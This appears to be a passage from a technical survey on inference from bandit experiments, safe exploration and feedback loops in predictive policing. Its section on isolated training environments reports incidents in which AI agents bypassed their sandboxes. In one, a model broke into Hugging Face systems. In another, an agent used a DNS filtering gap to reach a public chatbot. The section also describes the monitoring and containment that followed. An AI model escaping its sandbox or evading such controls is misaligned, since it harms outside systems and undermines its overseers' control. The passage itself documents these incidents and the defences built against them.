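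### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. This width is based on the assumption that the error, divided by its standard error, follows a normal distribution. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) prove in *Inference for Batched Bandits* that this assumption fails under Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and UCB when two options are equally good and the policy updates in a fixed number of batches.

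When one option is clearly better, the policy divides its trials in much the same way in every run. But when options are tied, early luck decides which one gets most of the trials, so the number of trials for each option varies from run to run and depends on the same noise that affects its average. Exact ties are rare, but Zhang and colleagues found that confidence intervals also miss the true value too often when the gap between options is small relative to the noise. More data would eventually help, but for any batch size, some gap is small enough to cause the same problem.

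Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, calculates the size of the problem for a version of the algorithm with Gaussian beliefs. Ordinary confidence intervals are valid in large samples for inferior options and for a sole best option. If two options tie for best, the estimate's error lies between −2.57 and 1.90 standard errors in 95% of runs, rather than the usual ±1.96. Interpolating in Han's table suggests that an ordinary 95% interval in that case covers the true value about 90% of the time.

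A correct interval for a tied option therefore runs from 1.90 standard errors below the average to 2.57 above it. Han's printed formula swaps the two numbers, which would cut coverage to about 91%. An analyst who doesn't know whether there is a tie could use 1.96 below and 2.57 above, which is wide enough for both ties and clear winners, though the theorem does not cover near-ties.

### Policies that leave ordinary intervals valid

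Recent work has looked for policies whose data need no special treatment. The central idea is stability, which T. L. Lai and C. Z. Wei introduced in 1982. A policy is stable if the number of times it tries each option, divided by some number fixed in advance, tends to 1. Long runs then divide their trials among the options in nearly the same way, and ordinary confidence intervals become valid.

UCB1 is stable when it updates after every trial, even if options tie, because its exploration bonus keeps evening out their trial counts. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) shows that MOSS, KL-UCB++ and seven related rules are unstable. These rules improve on UCB1's worst-case regret by shrinking the bonus for options with many trials.

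Praharaj and Khamaru left open whether any policy could be both stable and optimal in the worst case. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (Halder, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy whose regret is always within a constant multiple of √T can't meet a slightly stronger version of stability. The paper also modifies EXP3, a randomised policy, by adding a penalty that keeps the probability of choosing each action away from zero. This makes ordinary confidence intervals valid and raises regret by a factor that grows only as a power of log T.

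Thompson sampling can also be fixed. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) draws from a wider distribution than the agent's belief, and *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) shows that adding a bonus to the mean also works. Both changes make the policy explore more.

Stability does not remove the bias in averages. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate its leading term. Under UCB1, the average for an option tied with one other is too low by about σ/(2√(2 ln T)) standard errors, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reward. With σ = 0.5, that is 0.058 standard errors after 10,000 rounds and 0.048 after a million. The bias is small, but it shrinks very slowly. A one-sided test for whether the option falls below a given standard would give a false alarm about 5.6% of the time instead of 5%, and in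 a two-sided test the leading errors cancel. Within this family of policies, halving the bias roughly quadruples the regret.

### Weighting by propensity

The weighted estimate from the two-trial example works for any randomised policy whose propensities are known and above zero. For option w, each round gets the score

1(W = w)·Y / e,

where W is the option chosen, Y is the result and e is the propensity of w in that round. The indicator 1(W = w) equals 1 if the policy chose w and 0 otherwise. Analysts call the average of these scores the inverse-propensity estimate.

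A doubly robust estimate reduces the variance by adding a prediction m of the result, made before the round:

1(W = w)·Y / e + (1 − 1(W = w)/e)·m.

When the policy chose w, the score is the prediction plus the prediction error divided by e; otherwise, it is just the prediction. With correct propensities, the added term cancels the prediction's error on average, so even a bad prediction leaves the estimate unbiased. In the two-trial example, predicting 0.5 for the second trial cuts the variance from 0.375 to 0.25. The method is called doubly robust because, in ordinary studies where analysts must estimate the propensities, it still works in large samples if either the propensities or the predictions are right.

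*Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) uses the same two formulas to estimate the average result for the particular people in an experiment. This average makes sense even if people who arrive late differ from those who arrive early.

Removing the bias from an estimate doesn't make its confidence intervals valid. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of two identical treatments with mean zero. Each gets 50% of patients in the first half, and whichever looks better gets 90% in the second. In units of one patient's variance, both treatments' inverse-propensity scores have a variance of 2 in the first half. In the second half, the variance falls to 1.1 for the treatment that looked better and rises to 10 for the other. The error in a treatment's estimated mean is therefore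 a mixture of a narrow distribution and one about twice as wide, which isn't normal.

Their remedy is a weighted average of the scores. The simplest version gives each doubly robust score a weight proportional to √e, so every round contributes the same noise to the weighted sum. In the example, the average variance after an unlucky start would be (2 + 10)/2 = 6 with equal weights, and the new weights cut it to 3.8. The estimate's error divided by its estimated standard error is now approximately normal. The method allows propensities to shrink, but no faster than t^−α for some α below 1, so the policy must eventually explore more than a rule with the lowest possible regret would.

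Hadad and colleagues tested this on three options under Thompson sampling with a minimum propensity. Ordinary confidence intervals contained the true value far too rarely when the options were equal or nearly equal. Intervals from the weighted method had roughly correct coverage, even when the worst option got only about 50 of 100,000 trials. The ordinary average often had the smaller mean squared error, especially when the options differed a lot, so it can still be a good single estimate despite its bias.

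For policies that update in batches, Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the options within each batch, standardising each difference and then combining them. The policy fixes its probabilities before each batch begins, so results inside a batch can't influence how the batch divides its trials. The method also works when a seasonal rise or fall affects all options equally. In their simulations, it gave fewer false alarms than Hadad and colleagues' method with up to about 300 trials. From about 500 trials on, Hadad and colleagues' method also had the correct error rate and detected slightly more real differences, as long as conditions stayed constant.

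### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

All these intervals assume that the analyst fixed the sample size beforehand. In practice, people watch a running experiment and stop when the answer looks clear. Even with evenly randomised data, someone who applies an ordinary 5% test after each fifth of the data arrives will reject a true hypothesis about 14% of the time.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each point in time, that all contain the true value with 95% probability. The analyst can therefore stop collecting data at any time, for any reason, and the guarantee still holds. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) constructs such intervals for the value of a new policy, with guarantees at every sample size and few assumptions.

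Confidence sequences usually give wider intervals, and Hadad and colleagues found that those around the ordinary average were conservative. But sequences of this kind don't require propensities, so they also work with deterministic policies such as UCB1. They do require a known range for the results or a limit on their variance. A confidence sequence is practical for deciding when to stop, and a weighted interval for an experiment of fixed length.

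A randomised policy can guarantee enough data both to choose well and to estimate effects. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) studies settings where one person's treatment can affect another's outcome. It adds exploration to a regret-minimising policy such as EXP3, which on its own may try poor options too rarely for valid confidence sequences. With the added exploration, the confidence sequences are valid in large samples.

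### Judging a new policy from an old log

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed from data logged under an old one. If the new policy would take the logged action with probability π and the old one took it with propensity e, the simplest estimate is the average of (π/e)·Y, where Y is the outcome.

Suppose a website's log has 10,000 visits, with offer A shown 90% of the time and offer B 10%. A new policy would show each half the time. To evaluate it from this log, each result for A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each result for B a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The effective sample size, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights), is about 3,600. For a policy that always shows B, it is 1,000. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) supports using the effective sample size as a warning before an evaluation, since it helps rank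 estimates by risk. In a task with several decisions, the weights multiply, so a ratio of 2 at each of ten steps gives one record a weight of 1,024.

The weights exist only if, in every context, the old policy gave a positive probability to every action that the new one might take there. This condition is called overlap. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) notes that estimation is generally impossible without it. For example, if the old policy showed offer B 10% of the time overall but only to returning customers, the data doesn't help in judging B for new customers.

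Weak overlap makes estimates noisy, and where overlap is missing there is no data to estimate from. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) reports a simulation in which every method tested for learning a policy from a log got worse as the minimum probability fell. Capping large weights or dropping rare cases makes an estimate less noisy, but *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this usually changes the population the estimate describes. If the question was about the dropped cases, the estimate no longer answers it.

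A deterministic old policy is the extreme case. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators for ranked lists fail badly on such logs. It instead uses the randomness in users' clicks, an option limited to systems where people choose from a list.

Designers can choose a logging policy with later evaluations in mind. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that trying an action extremely rarely can be worse than leaving it out, because the variance added by its huge weight exceeds the reduction in bias. For yes-or-no results, a rough calculation puts the break-even point at about one expected success from that action in the whole log.

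The new policy may also learn as it runs, so its later choices would depend on results the old log doesn't contain. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) handles this by fitting a model of the environment to the log and running the new policy in it many times. Its main guarantee assumes that the old policy was fixed or settled down reliably, which excludes ordinary Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. The estimate also depends on the fitted model being right.

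### When the learner chose its own labels

Buying labels for a classifier raises a related problem. The learner selects unusual or difficult examples for labeling, so its average error on those examples overstates its error on typical ones. Training to minimize that average also gives unusual cases too much weight.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct this with weights. Suppose the learner labels M examples from a pool of N, and picks the m-th with probability q from those still unlabelled. Its error then gets the weight

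1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

If all remaining examples were equally likely to be picked, every weight is 1. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, the first example picked gets a weight of 0.40 if it was three times as likely to be picked as under uniform random choice, and 2.80 if it was a third as likely. Simple inverse-propensity weights would be wrong here because the learner can't pick the same example twice. As before, every remaining example must have some chance of being picked.

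The correction improved linear regression, where a few unusual data points can shift the fitted line. But it slightly worsened the performance of neural networks that classify images of digits, even though it removed the bias without increasing the variance.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, so its training error is too low as a measure of its error on new data. Choosing difficult examples makes the training error too high. The two biases partly cancel, so correcting only one leaves nothing to offset the other. For linear regression the overfitting was small, so there was little to cancel. They advise using the weights when testing a finished model, where overfitting no longer matters, and expect the weights to help training most when overfitting is slight.

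### Paying for valid estimates

Most of these methods need the policy to try every action with some minimum probability. In this example, a policy chooses between two options with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 over 10,000 rounds. It already favours the better option and picks the other only as often as the minimum requires. The last column is for a doubly robust estimate with good predictions.

| Minimum probability | Successes lost | Trials of the worse option | Standard error of its success rate |
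|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 5% | 50 | 500 | 0.022 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 500 | 5,000 | 0.007 |

At 1%, the 95% interval for the worse option extends about 0.10 either way, as much as the gap between the options. At 5%, it extends 0.044 either way, and the loss is less than 1% of the 6,000 available successes. Halving the standard error always quadruples the loss.

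A fixed minimum probability of 5% would lose 5,000 successes over a million rounds, the same as epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. A minimum of 0.5/√t loses about 10 in the first 10,000 rounds and 100 in a million, and it still meets Hadad and colleagues' condition. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that if effects drift, narrower intervals for the current effect require more frequent exploration. For intervals above a certain width, the data that the policy collects for its own learning are enough, with almost no extra regret.

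More detailed feedback also improves the tradeoff between regret and estimation accuracy. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) studies policies that choose several items at once. Seeing each item's result, and not just the total, allows much more accurate estimates for the same regret.

The 5% minimum does not make ordinary averages or their intervals valid, so the analyst still has to use the propensities. A simpler design splits a random 10% of customers evenly between the two options and lets the policy assign the rest. The worse option still gets at least 5% of customers, and ordinary intervals are valid for the random group if its size is fixed. But using only this group makes the estimate for the better option less precise.

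The log needs to contain:

- the facts about each case that the policy used, as they stood at the moment of choice;
- every available action and its probability, after any minimum, cap or business rule;
- the action that actually took place, and a note if a person or another program overrode the policy;
- the result and when it arrived, with a separate code for results that never came, since a missing result is not a failure;
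- the policy's version and the time of each update, so that analysts can separate batches;
- any predictions meant for a doubly robust estimate, saved before the result was known;
- the comparisons that the analysts plan to make and their rule for stopping, written down before the experiment starts.

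## Keeping exploration from doing damage

A policy that gives every action a minimum probability will eventually try the worst one too, which is unacceptable if that action could kill a patient or wreck an industrial plant.

Most guarantees about learning assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. In a bandit problem, for example, a bad choice reduces only that round's reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe other versions of the assumption. Some theorems assume that the agent is periodically reset to a starting state, and others that it can get from any state to any other. Sometimes the assumption is part of the definition of regret. If regret is measured only against the best the agent could still do from its current state, an agent that has made an irreversible mistake, such as driving a car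 off a cliff, incurs no further regret for it.

### Two doors

Plaut and colleagues use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why theorists need some such assumption. An agent must open one of two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which.

Suppose a policy opens the left door with probability p. Over T rounds, its expected regret is pT if the good door is on the right and (1 − p)T if it is on the left. The larger of these is at least T/2, so no policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. Opening a door reveals which one is good, but by then the agent can't use the information.

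Adding a safe third option doesn't restore the guarantee. If the agent can stay in the corridor for 0.6 per round, it earns 0.4 less per round than someone who knew which door was good. A Bayesian agent that thinks either door is equally likely to be the good one would still stay, since a door is worth only 0.5 on average. That decision is sensible given the agent's prior, but it doesn't guarantee low regret.

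### Why exploring everything ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents whose performance approaches the optimum, with probability 1, in every environment that a computer program could describe. The optimum here is the best performance possible from wherever the agent has ended up, so approaching it is a weaker requirement than low regret.

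They also assume that the true environment offers no way to secure nearly maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, every event either happens at some point or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated, meaning that it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They argue that in the real world this would mean a huge loss of ability.

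The proof starts with an agent that has tried some course of action a hundred times without benefit. Some possible environment would have looked identical so far but gives maximal reward forever after the next try. An agent that must do well in every environment can't ignore this one, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every failure. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 tries and below 1% after 500.

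The theorem describes the limit of infinite time and gives no estimate of when the disaster will happen. It also applies only to an agent that treats every computable environment as possible. Designers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving the agent reliable knowledge of its surroundings, or by no longer requiring it to perform optimally in every environment.

An agent that maximises expected reward under its prior may stop exploring, as in an example from Cohen and colleagues. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 1/2 probability that it never switches. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a try at step 100 fails, the probability that the action will ever give a reward is only 1/103. Another try would then lower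 the expected average to at most 0.455, so the agent never tries the second action again. This is incomplete learning, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable in a dangerous environment.

### Staying above a share of a known baseline

A company with a website that already works may be willing to lose a little revenue on experiments, but not a lot. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) formalizes this by requiring that, at every moment, the agent's total reward be at least 1 − α times what the default option would have earned. With α = 0.1, experiments can cost at most 10% of the default's revenue. The agent's budget for experiments is the amount by which its total reward exceeds this minimum.

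*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the usual procedure. The agent selects a candidate action with a standard rule such as UCB, and takes it only if the budget and the action's estimated performance are enough to satisfy the constraint. Otherwise it takes the default action.

Suppose the default offer earns a steady 0.60 per visitor and a new offer earns 1 or nothing. With α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.54 per visitor. Each default offer adds 0.06 to the budget, and a failed trial of the new offer uses up 0.54. To be sure of staying above the floor, the agent must have at least 0.54 in the budget before each trial.

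| Visitors | Offer | Result | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Default | 0.60 each | 0.54 |
| 10 | New | 0 | 0.00 |
| 11–19 | Default | 0.60 each | 0.54 |
| 20 | New | 1 | 1.00 |
| 21 | New | 0 | 0.46 |
| 22–23 | Default | 0.60 each | 0.58 |
| 24 | New | 0 | 0.04 |

After 24 visitors the shop has earned 13.00, just above the floor of 12.96. If an offer always failed, the shop would show it to one visitor in ten.

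The table applies the constraint to rewards actually received, as in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020). Earlier work required the constraint to hold with high probability for expected rewards, so the agent can use what it has learned. Once it is confident that the new offer succeeds at least 30% of the time, a trial uses up only 0.24, the amount saved over four default visitors. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to a baseline whose reward the agent has to estimate as it goes.

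*Conservative Bandits* proves that, when rewards are random draws from fixed distributions, applying the constraint only at the end would not allow a better regret guarantee than applying it at every moment. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a much stricter constraint, under which each choice must have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's. An offer that succeeds half the time would then be forbidden however large the budget, because 0.50 is below the required 0.54. The agent has to judge such offers from the results of others, which is possible in that paper's setting because reward is a linear function of an action's features.

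All these versions depend on a limit to the loss from any one trial. They can work when earnings from nine ordinary visitors cover one failed offer, but not at a chemical plant, where no number of uneventful shifts can make up for an explosion.

### Enlarging a safe region step by step

Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 for cases where even a single violation is unacceptable. It needs at least one setting known to be safe at the start and a limit on how fast safety can change between neighbouring settings.

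Suppose a plant's safety margin must not fall below zero and can change by at most 2 per degree. If the margin is 6 at 50 degrees, every setting from 47 to 53 degrees is safe. If a test at 53 then finds a margin of 3, the safe region extends to 54.5. When measurements are noisy, the agent uses the lowest plausible margin. Within the safe region, it tests settings that might be the best or might expand the region.

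If the assumptions hold, then with high probability the agent never breaks the limit, and it gets close to the best setting it can reach safely. It will not cross an unsafe gap to reach a better setting. The guarantee fails if safety can change faster than the designer assumed, as it might at a temperature where a reaction runs away.

A mobile robot must also check that it can get back, because a ledge can be safe to stand on but impossible to leave. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which reviews such methods, adds that the robot must recheck its return paths and safety estimates against current physical conditions before exploring further. If no available trial passes these checks, the robot must stop exploring.

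In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) study an agent that doesn't know the dynamics of its system. The agent draws a finite set of models of how the system might behave and accepts only plans that meet the safety constraints under all of them. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they report safe exploration in simulation and on a physical robot. The number of models matters because a small sample can miss a danger. If one in twenty plausible models predicts that a plan will cause a crash, there is about a 60% chance that ten independent draws will include none of those models.

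### Limits on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning is easier to apply to large problems. The designer assigns a cost to unsafe events, separate from the reward, and the agent maximises expected reward while keeping the expected cost per episode below a set limit.

The limit applies to expected cost, which is an average, so individual episodes can still exceed it. If a collision costs 1 and d is 0.01, a policy that crashes once in a hundred episodes complies, even though it would crash about 10,000 times in a million training episodes. The agent may also exceed the limit during training, because it has to estimate costs from experience, and an agent that starts with no knowledge of collisions learns their cost by colliding. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that sampling and approximation errors can push expected cost above the limit.

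*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated tasks, measures how far algorithms exceed the cost limit over all of training. This is useful because two algorithms with the same final reward and cost can do very different amounts of damage during training. The algorithm P3O learned faster on five of eight tasks than two Lagrangian methods, which raise the penalty for violations while cost is above the limit. But P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on all but one task. On a task with a simulated humanoid, its average overshoot during training was larger than the limit itself.

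Safety violations tend to come early. In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they became much rarer later in training. Stricter safety specifications led to more violations, since a narrower safe region is easier to leave. These counts come from simulation, so they show which algorithms violate the specifications and when, but not how often a physical robot would break something.

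One way to stop individual violations is to use a shield, a separate program that checks every action before the agent carries it out. A shield works during and after learning, but it can be no more reliable than its model of what is dangerous. According to *Physical AI*, such a model is difficult to build for tasks in which a robot handles objects.

### Practising in simulation

Designers often let an agent make its worst mistakes in a simulator, where a robot that falls over harms nobody. This guarantees nothing about the real system unless the simulator models danger accurately. A simulator fitted to records of normal operation may be least accurate about accidents, because the records contain so few of them.

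One remedy is to vary the simulated conditions widely and let the agent adapt cautiously afterwards. *Who Improves the Robot?* describes a method that pretrains a robot under varied simulated conditions, then continues training with a cost limit and a penalty for changing the policy's most important parameters. In robot experiments, the method adapted with less forgetting and kept average costs under control in the conditions tested, though this doesn't rule out individual violations.

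### Asking for help

Someone who already knows that an action is dangerous can warn an agent before it tries the action. In 2020 Cohen and Hutter proposed an agent that considers a set of plausible world models and picks the policy with the best worst case across them. Because this pessimism discourages exploration, the agent sometimes lets a mentor, either a person or an existing safe policy, choose its actions. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause a kind of event that has never happened before, and that its performance will eventually match or exceed the mentor's.

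Mentee, an agent proposed by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, leaves all exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. Over time, its probability of deferring falls to zero and it does at least as well as the mentor. In a small simulated environment with a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and agents designed to be optimal in every environment. Both designs are mathematical ideals, because exact Bayesian reasoning about so many possible environments is impractical. Mentee also needs a mentor that can be trusted not to cause the harm in question.

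*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian reasoning. In its model, each round has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent aims to maximise the product of these chances. The usual benchmark, regret of √T over T rounds, is too weak for this. Over 10,000 rounds it allows a total regret of 100, or 0.01 per round. If that were a 1% chance of catastrophe in each round, the agent would survive with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The goal is therefore for the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

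They assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Copying the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x raises the chance of catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Even so, they prove that in general an agent must keep asking the mentor at a steady rate, or in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in ordinary problems, where no mistake is catastrophic, both the total extra risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks go to zero.

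Their 2025 work with Liévano-Karim extends this to earning reward in environments with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so it includes all the reward the agent loses by driving off a cliff.

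The guarantee is weak when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With n numbers, the bound on regret grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants, the bound on average regret per step falls to a tenth after 10,000 steps for n = 1, but only after 10²² steps for n = 10. This is a worst-case bound, and practical problems may be easier. The model also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent must act. A doctor supervising a surgical robot may have time to answer, but a backup driver often won't.

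### Isolated training environments

Language models now train as agents that run code and search the web, so their exploration can affect other people's computers. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI research model bypassed the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

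The next failure came on September 20, during a search task. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent's traffic should have gone to a stored copy of the web. Instead, the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to send a question to a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

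The monitoring worked. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But two and a half hours passed before the run was stopped. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

In November OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a summary by 日本時事新聞, frontier training now runs without live internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model can do, a virtual machine separates each job from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also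 stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, even if the researcher's program has no way to stop it.

OpenAI relies on isolation at this stage because it can't yet count on alignment alone (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. Models in training haven't finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Research runs can also be larger than anything the public uses, such as one that put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

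A stored copy of the web is a kind of simulator. An agent can search it freely without affecting anyone, but can learn only from pages that somebody saved. Isolation can also make a test less realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given agents internet access during cyber evaluations to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a few runs the agents used it against real systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, then tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

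These precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, and said that securing its research environments had caused great cost and delays.

### When caution prevents learning

Caution can slow or even stop learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ATACOM, an existing safety layer for robots, keeps them within their constraints but slows learning, especially at the beginning. In simulated tests in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), the algorithm SafeDreamer had very few violations but earned far less reward. It stopped improving in complex environments where other algorithms learned successfully.

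A tighter limit may not make the agent safer. In the same tests, a Lagrangian method with a cost limit of 2 per episode earned less reward and was less safe than the same method with a limit of 25. A plausible reason is that the tighter limit kept the agent from learning to move well, so it ran into things more often.

Simulators, existing records and mentors can still provide information about a forbidden action without putting the real system at risk. In the two-door problem with 1,000 rounds, advice from someone who knows the right door is worth up to 500 rounds' reward, so it can be worth getting even if that means giving up many rounds' reward.

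Sometimes nobody has tried an action before, so there are no records or experts to consult about its effects. Developers of a new drug, for example, test it on cells and animals first, then give small doses to a few volunteers. Each stage exposes people to limited harm while providing evidence about whether the next one is acceptable. This works only if small doses give some warning of what larger ones will do.

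Under the model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a language model facing a possibly irreversible outcome should accept a worse expected result in exchange for less variance, because "missed opportunities can usually be revisited while catastrophic errors cannot". But an agent won't revisit a banned action on its own, so whoever bans one should record why and what evidence would lift the ban, and assign someone to look for that evidence.

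## Finding feedback loops in systems already in use

Many police departments, lenders and tax offices act on predictions, record what follows, and use the record to make the next predictions, though they seldom think of themselves as running a learning agent. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Ads* that many public agencies already make sequential decisions this way without formalising the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The result can be a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data its operators train it on next.

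### Patrols and crime records

Suppose a police department has one patrol and two districts with equal crime. The first district has 10 recorded crimes and the second has 9. Each morning the patrol goes to the district with more recorded crime, and only the patrol adds to the record. The first district therefore receives every patrol. If the patrol finds a crime every other day, the count after 100 days is 60 to 9, and the first district appears to have more than six times as much crime as the second. This is another case of incomplete learning, but here the false belief keeps getting stronger.

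Real departments also record crimes that the public reports, but for some offences the figures can depend mainly on enforcement. Isaac (2018) recounts in *Human in the Loop* that New York police changed their strategy on public marijuana possession in the 1990s. Arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, mostly in Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated what happens when a prediction program learns from such records. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of policing software, which borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks. For each square on a city map, it predicts crime at the rate

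λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the square's background rate and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of past recorded crimes there. Each recorded crime raises the prediction, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω.

Police in Oakland, California, had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of neighbourhoods as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac estimated from a national health survey that drug use was spread much more evenly. They ran a predictive policing algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

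So far this shows only that biased records produce biased predictions. To test for a loop, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and added those extra crimes to its data. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares then kept rising further above the rate elsewhere.

The Markup (2021) notes that the study involved no actual PredPol predictions, and critics questioned its estimates of where drug crimes happen. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the second result doesn't depend on those estimates, since the loop would make even representative data unrepresentative. The reply is right, but the result does depend on the assumed 20%.

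### Why small differences run away

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain the loop with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Each day the department draws a ball to decide where to patrol, then puts it back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

This rule is less extreme than the one above because both districts keep some chance of a patrol, but the patrol shares still don't reliably settle at the districts' true shares of crime. If the districts have equal crime, the long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. Starting from 10 and 9, the first district's final share would fall between roughly 31% and 74% in 95% of cities.

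If crime rates differ at all, even if they are 10% and 11%, the urn eventually settles on the higher-crime district with probability 1, but this can take a very long time. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with 10 balls of each colour would need about 350 billion recorded crimes at those rates before the higher-crime district's share reached 90%. A real department with rates this close would see the effects of early luck rather than the theorem's limit.

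The process is much faster when rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts, using estimated drug use as the true crime rate and giving each record a 1% chance of deletion per day. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the district with the higher rate. Within 1,000 simulated days, the urn model was sending essentially all of them there.

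Crimes reported by the public weaken the loop, because people can report them no matter where police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and both match the true rates, the busier district's share is about 60% under the paper's equations, close to the correct 56.7%. But reports may not match the true rates. Isaac cites research linking a 10% increase in police officers per head to a 1.5% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. Another study found that 911 calls in Milwaukee fell by 22,200 after police beat Frank Jude.

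Ensign and colleagues correct for the feedback loop by discarding some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, the department keeps each crime discovered in A with probability 10% and each one discovered in B with probability 90%. Each district's expected contribution to the data is then 0.09 times its crime rate (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B), so the difference in patrols cancels out. This is a version of propensity weighting that drops records instead of reweighting them. In 300 simulated years with the PredPol algorithm, predictions were noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

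Like other kinds of propensity weighting, the correction needs some patrols in both districts, so it would not work with the morning rule in the opening example.

### What a field trial found

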